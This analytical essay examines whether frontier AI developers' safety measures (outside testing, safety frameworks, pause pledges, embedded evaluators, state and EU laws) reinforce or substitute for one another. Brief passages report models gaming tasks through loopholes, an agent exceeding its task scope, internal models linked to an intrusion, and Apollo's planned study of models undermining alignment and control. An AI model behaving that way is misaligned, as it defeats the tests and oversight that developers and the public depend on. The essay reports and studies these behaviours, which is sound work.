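Developers that accept outside checks don't necessarily have safer models, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of safety. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems, has run its own tests on models that are already available, which it can do without a developer's invitation. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often the models cheated by exploiting loopholes to score well on a task without completing it. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra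 and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, but 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was worse than the 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Google did better on another measure, as its larger models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

### Are fees, delay or secrecy the obstacle?

There is only weak evidence that evaluators' fees are the main obstacle to outside testing. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have the fewest resources of the nine companies, and none of them has outside tests on record. But Alibaba and xAI have none either, and they have plenty of money. If four of the nine companies had adopted outside testing at random, all four would have been among the six richest about 12% of the time, so the link with wealth could easily be a coincidence.

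Fees are also unlikely to explain which developers adopt verifiable practices. Mistral has raised billions of euros, so it could easily pay for a basic audit, and some evaluators don't charge. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no financial ties to METR or to the British and American government testers, apart from giving testers credits to use its models. The richest companies also don't accept the most thorough checks, since Google DeepMind and Meta promise no audit, while Anthropic does.

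A company worried about delay would prefer tests that are short or don't hold anything up. The two-to-three-week limit fits this, as does the timing at OpenAI, where outside testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely internally. The model could therefore already do harm before anyone outside had finished checking it. But Meta said its outside tests were complete before broad internal use, so commercial pressure doesn't seem to force companies to finish testing later.

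Secrecy explains well why developers were more willing to let outsiders test their models than examine their methods. Four companies had outside tests, only Anthropic promised a general review of its procedures, and none had independent experts review its own safety tests. But a company that feared lawsuits would probably make the same choices, since a review of its internal records could turn up embarrassing facts that a test of the model would miss.

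Fear of exposure explains much less about which companies adopt outside testing. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download and study, which reveals far more than a few weeks of supervised testing would. Yet they were not among the first to invite testers in, as they should have been if fear of exposure decided the matter. Perhaps they see little point, because outsiders can test the models after release anyway. But testing before release matters more for these models, because a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

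### Do similar developers make different choices?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are probably the most similar of the nine, since they compete for many of the same customers with models of similar ability. All three have outside tests. Their choices could be strategic complements, or they could have responded to the same outside pressure. Their choices could also be strategic substitutes if testing is cheap enough to be worthwhile for all three.

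Anthropic promised a review of its procedures, OpenAI promised audits of its security, and Google DeepMind promised neither. OpenAI also named many more outside testers than Anthropic did. This looks a little like how dial-up internet providers avoided each other's modem standards, since each company offers a kind of assurance that its closest rival lacks. However, two companies with different histories and managers would probably differ in some respects even if neither paid attention to the other.

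xAI is the only American company of the five without outside tests on record, and it could be the firm in the pricing example that does well by serving customers who care least about safety. If so, it should become more interested in testing if its rivals gave it up. There is a simpler explanation, though. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team at all, and a company that does little safety work of its own has little for outsiders to verify, whatever its rivals do.

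The effect of high entry costs is even harder to assess, because a single table can't show whether the share of adopters changes when a company joins or leaves the frontier.

Differences in customers don't explain the pattern well either. If they did, developers that sell to businesses and governments would accept more checks than those that serve the public. Anthropic fits, but Mistral also sells to businesses and governments and has no outside tests on record. Meta, which makes its money from advertising on social networks, used eight outside firms, some of them as advisers. None of the four adopters has had its own tests independently reviewed. This might be because buyers want only a minimum of evidence, but secrecy would also explain it.

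### Signatures and nationality

The four companies with outside tests are all American or have an American parent, all signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and all had joined the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024. None of the other five had signed the commitments or joined the Forum by then. Four companies picked at random from the nine would have a 1 in 126 chance of being exactly the four with outside tests.

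But those four are not a random sample. The White House approached leading companies in its own country, and xAI had announced its existence only nine days before the first signing. The signatories were therefore established American developers that had evaluators and government testers nearby and faced similar political pressure. Any of these facts might explain their choices as well as signing does. The Chinese companies also work under a different system, in which regulators' draft rules and technical standards may matter more than voluntary promises.

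In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Wang and colleagues list xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) among the signatories. The signatories agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing the risks of their models. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found no record of outside tests before release at any of these three companies, and neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a safety framework. This suggests that signing a promise is not enough to make a developer accept outside checks, since these three had the furthest to go and should have changed the most.

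## How have developers reacted when a rival strengthened or dropped a commitment?

A list of which developers accept which checks can't show whether they influence one another, but their reactions to each other's changes might. Suppose one developer strengthens a commitment. The others may hold back, match it or ignore it, depending on how the choices interact. If it drops a commitment, the predictions reverse:

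| How the choices interact | A rival strengthens a commitment | A rival drops a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic substitutes | Hold back or do less | Do more |
| Strategic complements | Match it | Drop it too |
| No interaction | No change | No change |

Since 2023, Anthropic has given other developers three clear occasions to react. It published a safety framework, later gave up its promise to pause, and then offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Each time, other events were also putting pressure on several developers at once, so the dates of their decisions matter as much as the decisions in judging whether they were reacting to Anthropic.

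### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, promising to introduce specific safeguards as its models became more dangerous and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic hoped this would start a "race to the top" in which other developers adopted similar policies.

Several developers published safety policies after a rival had done so. OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it was working on a policy and published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed in February 2025, though *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Brittney Gallagher, describes xAI's first draft as largely placeholders. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies'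 safety policies.

The dates suggest that governments had a lot to do with rivals publishing safety policies after Anthropic did, though this also looks like strategic complementarity, since Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have made rivals less willing to publish their own. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI's announcement came a few days before that summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish frameworks by a third summit, in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs that month. All four did so 17 months after Anthropic, which is hard to explain if they were mainly copying it.

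Anthropic may still have influenced other developers by giving governments an example to point to. That would also be a form of complementarity, because Anthropic's adoption would have increased what the others gained by adopting. However, this effect would depend on governments continuing to ask for commitments.

A framework is cheap to publish, so a harder test is whether a company follows it when it gets in the way of a release. Gallagher describes three cases from 2025 and 2026 in which companies seem to have put the release first:

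- xAI's full framework, published in August 2025, ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
- OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which Gallagher argues should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers didn't intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.
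- Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material improvement. It then released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and at first pointed to the evaluations of the older model. It later added that it had done further safety tests.

The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and each company defended its actions. Still, these cases suggest that rivals copied Anthropic's idea of a framework more readily than they accepted limits on what they could release.

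### Why developers weakened their promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the central promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan thought such commitments made less sense when rivals hadn't made and kept similar ones, which is an example of strategic complementarity.

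Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave a second explanation. He wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model was dangerous could force a very expensive slowdown. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

An example shows how these explanations fit together. Suppose a promise to pause is worth $1 billion a year to a developer because customers, staff and governments trust the developer more. Pausing would cost the developer $10 billion if its rivals kept going, but only $2 billion if they paused too.

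| Chance that the promise requires a pause this year | Expected cost if rivals keep going | Expected cost if rivals also pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | $0.6 billion |

A promise to pause is worth making while dangerous capabilities seem far off, whatever rivals do. Once those capabilities seem close, a developer benefits from keeping the promise only if its rivals would pause too. It might therefore make the promise alone in 2023 and drop it in 2026, even if its rivals' behavior hadn't changed.

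The example also illustrates Karnofsky's concern. When a model nears the threshold, the developer's own staff judge whether it is still safe, and deciding that it is could save the developer $10 billion. Dropping the promise removes this temptation, so Anthropic may find it easier to be honest about what its models can do. Having independent experts review the company's tests could have reduced the temptation without ending the promise, but the Future of Life Institute found no such reviews at any developer.

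Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted the retreat. In July 2024, as Gallagher notes, they argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. On this view, a developer would weaken its promise even without a reckless rival.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

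Developers had made exceptions for competitors' behaviour before Anthropic's change. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

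Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced similar exceptions over the next six months. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards would do much less good unless the whole industry used them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

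These clauses are the most direct evidence that developers see at least some safety measures as strategic complements, because they put in writing that a company may do less if its rivals do less. They could also be excuses, because the company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and usually can't see them.

A clause like this might even make the industry safer. A developer has less to gain from weakening its safeguards first if it knows its rivals will respond by weakening theirs, just as the threat of a race can discourage cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But this works only if developers can tell when a rival has weakened its safeguards. A developer that wrongly believes a rival has done so may weaken its own and give everyone else a reason to follow.

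By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index, whose findings Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the index grades do, because anyone can compare old and new versions of a published framework.

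If promises to pause were strong substitutes, Anthropic's retreat should have made such a promise more valuable to a rival, who could have used it to attract worried customers and researchers. The reviewers found the opposite at Anthropic's closest competitors. Complementarity explains this well, but so does the fact that dangerous capabilities were getting closer, which made the promise more burdensome for all of these developers at about the same time.

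A weaker promise doesn't necessarily lead to riskier behaviour. ITPro reported that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because an agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. But outsiders can't rely on a company to stop if it has reserved the right to carry on.

### The promises of September 2026

Outside evaluators were getting more access before any company promised to embed them. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each developer, then a public one after the developers had approved what it could disclose.

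After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so the teams could verify whether the companies kept their safety commitments, and said Anthropic would do this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day that OpenAI would too.

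*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already negotiating over a different kind of outside check, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Those talks began after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body in July. Within days of Amodei's essay, Elon Musk suggested that developers test each other's models, and OpenAI backed a bill in Congress that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

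Soon afterwards, on 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for evaluators to assess and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles included giving developers time to fix problems before evaluators published them. This could prevent criminals from exploiting a flaw, but it also means the public learns about problems later.

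The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promised outside auditing, followed a week later. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The accord is voluntary, and a company could satisfy it without giving anyone the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman had offered.

### What Anthropic's evaluators received

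Anthropic's first embedding partner was Accenture, a consulting company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. They already had a large business partnership, announced in December 2025, to help other companies use Anthropic's Claude models. That makes Accenture an awkward choice, because the conditions that outside evaluators also published on 18 September would bar assessors from doing other significant business with the developer.

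METR doesn't have this problem, since it accepts no payment for its assessments. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture.

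Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News, Anthropic also encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, about becoming an evaluator.

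Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's team of six is too small to audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some problems unexamined. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams with decades of established practice.

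### What OpenAI's evaluators received

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, covering agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, and Apollo and Transluce have published the most detail about theirs.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
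| **Access** | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| **Conversations with staff** | Encouraged | Employees selected by OpenAI | Employees approved by OpenAI |
| **Publication** | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions elsewhere |

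Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. The team will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Under a further restriction quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

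Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. Apollo could publish this if it found the warning and the reply in the records it can see. If it couldn't find them and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. No developer had this kind of independent review in June. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The public therefore won't see some of the evidence that embedded evaluators are best placed to provide, which matters because internal models caused the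 intrusion at Hugging Face. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

Transluce has kept some important protections. It accepts no payment, has editorial control of its report, and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It also plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two organisations haven't settled the details.

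Goodfire's role is less like an audit, because it will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. It will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

The most useful comparison is between METR's access at Anthropic and at OpenAI, because its expertise and reputation are the same at both and so can't explain a difference. At Anthropic, METR assesses the company's risks, incidents and practices. At OpenAI, it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, and has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR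 had proposed.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought these agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that evaluators need to talk to employees, who can tell them what they have overlooked.

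Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He may hold a grudge, but he knows the subject well because he had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators can investigate and gives each evaluator different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the published agreements support both points.

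OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

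OpenAI is right that the industry hasn't agreed on standards, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But evaluators had published minimum conditions two months before OpenAI announced its agreements, and Transluce will use their standard to document its own terms. The lack of an official standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave METR less than Anthropic did.

The agreements still allow much more than OpenAI did before. The three people who investigated the July intrusion spent at most 18 working days on site in total, while six people from Apollo will spend about 500 over four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise.

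OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy the accord, and finds it telling that the company mentioned the accord but not Altman's promise. A weak common pledge may therefore have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the one it had set for itself 17 days earlier.

### What other developers have signed

Google, Meta and xAI were among the six signatories of the White House Accord, but their signatures are weak evidence of what access they will allow. Microsoft did not sign.

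Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have announced an embedded evaluator by late November 2026, but it has tried another approach. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published in August before Amodei's essay, describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. The pilot addresses the secrecy problem in testing a model, but it wouldn't show an outsider how the company makes its decisions.

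xAI is one of the companies that have given METR access to their models and free use of them, according to METR. Musk's idea of having competitors test each other's models would go further in one respect, because rivals have the skill to find flaws and a reason to publicise them. They would also have a reason to exaggerate, and developers that worry about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors are unlikely to invite the competitors in. It is less clear what Meta, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to beyond these steps.

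### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

Altman's promise was almost certainly a response to Amodei's. He made it on the day that Amodei published his essay, two months after the intrusion at Hugging Face. At least in their announcements, the two companies behaved as if their choices were strategic complements.

But a promise like this is easy to make and doesn't bind the speaker. Economists call such statements cheap talk. The agreements came 65 days later, and by then OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had signed the accord, and California was preparing to sue it over the same intrusion. California filed the suit on 16 November, and Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, so the filing can't have prompted the Transluce agreement, but OpenAI may have known that legal trouble was coming.

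Anthropic was under pressure too. ITPro describes the Hugging Face incident as the start of a wave of similar admissions, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported incidents linked to faulty test environments. Reuters reported that Anthropic only became more flexible about what evaluators could publish as the talks went on. So both companies might have moved towards embedded evaluators even without watching each other.

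A hypothetical example shows why the outcome can't settle the matter. Suppose developer A has given evaluators deep access, and developer B is choosing between no access, limited access and deep access. Limited access reduces B's payoff by 4, and deep access reduces it by 16. The table shows B's payoff before these reductions.

| Explanation | Value to B of having evaluators | Extra value to B of deep access | B's choice if A gives none | B's choice if A gives limited access | B's choice if A gives deep access |
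|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements in having evaluators, substitutes in depth | 2 if A has none, otherwise 10 | 6 if A gives deep access, otherwise 13 | None | Deep | Limited |
| Complements in both | 2 if A has none, otherwise 10 | 8 if A gives deep access, otherwise 2 | None | Limited | Limited |
| No interaction, after an incident that affects everyone | 10 | 6 | Limited | Limited | Limited |

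Under every explanation, B gives limited access in the last column, which is the only one anyone has observed. If making promises has no downside, B might also promise deep access in all three cases.

Pure cheap talk fits less well, because OpenAI could have left the promise unfulfilled without penalty but has instead accepted months of work by people who can publish unflattering findings. There is also little evidence for substitution in depth. OpenAI gave less access than Anthropic did, but that could be because it has more to hide, faces greater legal risk or values evaluation less. Showing substitution would require evidence that OpenAI would have allowed more access if Anthropic had allowed less.

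Changes at one company over the next year could provide better evidence. For example, Anthropic might enlarge METR's team or move SecureBio to a higher tier. If OpenAI then gave Transluce noticeably broader access in 2027, that would support complementarity, especially if no new incident or law had affected both companies in the meantime. If OpenAI instead extended its evaluators' access after Anthropic cut back, substitution would be the better explanation.

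## How much of the pattern do law and company motives explain?

While Anthropic and OpenAI were reacting to each other's promises, governments were writing rules for both. Each company also had its own motives, such as its founders' beliefs and its need to keep its staff. If law and these motives explain more of the pattern, competition between developers explains less of it.

### Which laws bind which developers

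By late 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models:

| Law | Main safety duty | Start date | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Not every year, though a voluntary code asks for outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | Not required |
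| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | 1 January 2028 | Required every year |

The three states' laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, puts the strictest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so Google DeepMind meets the revenue threshold through Alphabet.

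Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

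So no state law required an outside audit in 2026, and the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond what these laws demanded.

Illinois's audit will examine the company more than its models. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework, and must assess the developer's internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify any redactions.

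This comes close to requiring a verifiable safety commitment, except that the developer writes it. The law lists topics that a framework must cover, such as how the company uses outsiders to assess risks, but does not specify how much the company must do, so a developer that promises little will find the audit easier to pass.

### Who signed the European code

The EU's code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers aren't on the list.

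Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act and show that they do so in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They also miss out on the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). However, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

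The safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, though it allows exceptions, such as when a company can't find suitable evaluators. The code alone doesn't seem to decide who accepts outside checks. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found outside tests on record for Meta, which hadn't signed the chapter, but none for Mistral or xAI, which had. Overall, three of the five signatories it graded had outside tests on record, compared with one of the four non-signatories. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 36% of the time.

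Mistral's failing grade also shows that being based in Europe is not enough to earn a passing one. This isn't very surprising, because the AI Act covers any company that offers its models in the EU, so Mistral and OpenAI face the same rules. The institute also collected its evidence before August 2026, when the Commission was due to gain the power to fine model developers. Mistral may have given regulators documents that the public can't see.

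### How a legal duty changes the decision

A developer adopts a verifiable practice when the value of adopting it, V(k), plus the penalty it expects to pay for refusing, P, is at least the cost, F.

In the earlier example, five developers with verification costs of 15, 25, 35, 45 and 60 compete for a fixed pool of business worth 120. Without a penalty, the three with the lowest costs adopt. If every developer that refuses expects to pay 20, the fourth adopts too, because its share of 30 plus the avoided penalty exceeds its cost of 45. The third still adopts, although it dropped out when the government gave the fourth a subsidy of 20. A general penalty doesn't push anyone out, because it gives every developer the same extra reason to adopt. At a penalty of 40, all five adopt.

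Their choices are still strategic substitutes, but nobody could tell from their behaviour. The same problem will affect research on real developers after 2028. If xAI has a yearly audit then, researchers won't be able to infer from it what xAI would have done without the law. They will have to look at how far each developer goes beyond the legal minimum. That may not be far. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that the legal minimum can become the most that companies do when they aim only to comply.

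The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. In Illinois, it is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. A moderately thorough audit might cost $1 million or more in fees alone, and a developer might fear losing much more through leaked secrets. It could therefore be cheaper to refuse the audit and pay the penalty, although customers and investors might react badly to a company that openly broke the law. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

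California's SB 813 offers a small reward instead of a penalty. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is relevant to the case but not conclusive. This could make a voluntary audit more attractive to developers that fear lawsuits, and OpenAI now has reason to fear them.

### Adopting before the deadline

Developers may adopt a practice before a law requires it, but a future requirement doesn't automatically give them a reason to start early. Suppose an audit system costs $6 million to set up and $2 million a year to run, and brings in $2.3 million a year of extra profit. At 10% annual interest on the setup cost, the system costs $2.6 million a year, so the developer would lose $0.3 million a year by adopting it. If a law requires the system from 2028, starting in 2027 would still cost the developer $0.3 million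 more than waiting.

The decision changes if waiting makes compliance more expensive. If a rush for scarce auditors would raise the set-up cost to $7 million in 2028, starting a year early saves $0.7 million. A developer might also start early to practice privately before it has to publish an auditor's findings.

Early adopters can influence the rules too. SB 813 directs California's agency to consider existing standards and best practices, and to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The agency should also accept developers' existing audits that meet the new requirements, where practical. Illinois calls for audits that follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which barely exist yet for frontier AI. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI are now testing could therefore become the standard for everyone.

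OpenAI has openly tried to shape the rules. MultiState reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". This fits anticipatory compliance, but a company that wanted to avoid stricter rules might also do it.

### Did safety frameworks follow the law?

If legal deadlines explained why developers published safety frameworks, most of them should have appeared shortly before August 2025 or January 2026. The dates don't fit well:

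| Developer | First framework | Time relative to the EU's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 22 months before |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 19 months before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 14 months before |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | About 6 months before |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 | About 6 months before; same month |
| Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | At least 10 months late, if the duty applied and required publication |

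European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after Anthropic had already published its policy. Government summits fit the publication dates of later policies better, but a summit can explain when a company published its framework without explaining why it had one.

xAI is the best case for the influence of law. It signed up to the EU's safety chapter at the end of July 2025 and published its full framework the next month, when the EU's duties began. It may also just have been finishing its earlier draft.

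Law explains even less of what the frameworks promise. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the EU's duties and California's law both took effect, and several developers weakened their promises to pause. Neither law required such promises, so developers could comply by publishing a framework and still weaken or remove the promise to pause, its most demanding part.

The laws may even have encouraged companies to promise less. California can already fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, and Illinois will be able to. Breaking a promise used to be merely embarrassing, but now it can lead to a lawsuit. Less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that the law was the reason, because Anthropic blamed its competitors and the possible fine is tiny compared with the cost of a pause.

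### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a legal minimum for safety can make a product less safe. It models a supply chain in which a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then does some safety work, and the specialist can add more.

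In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies share the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

| Minimum level of safety | Added by the developer | Added by the specialist | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
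|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 for the specialist lowers safety because the developer can stop contributing to it. The specialist must then reach 0.49 alone or leave the market, and it still makes a small profit by staying. The developer keeps half the revenue and spends nothing on safety.

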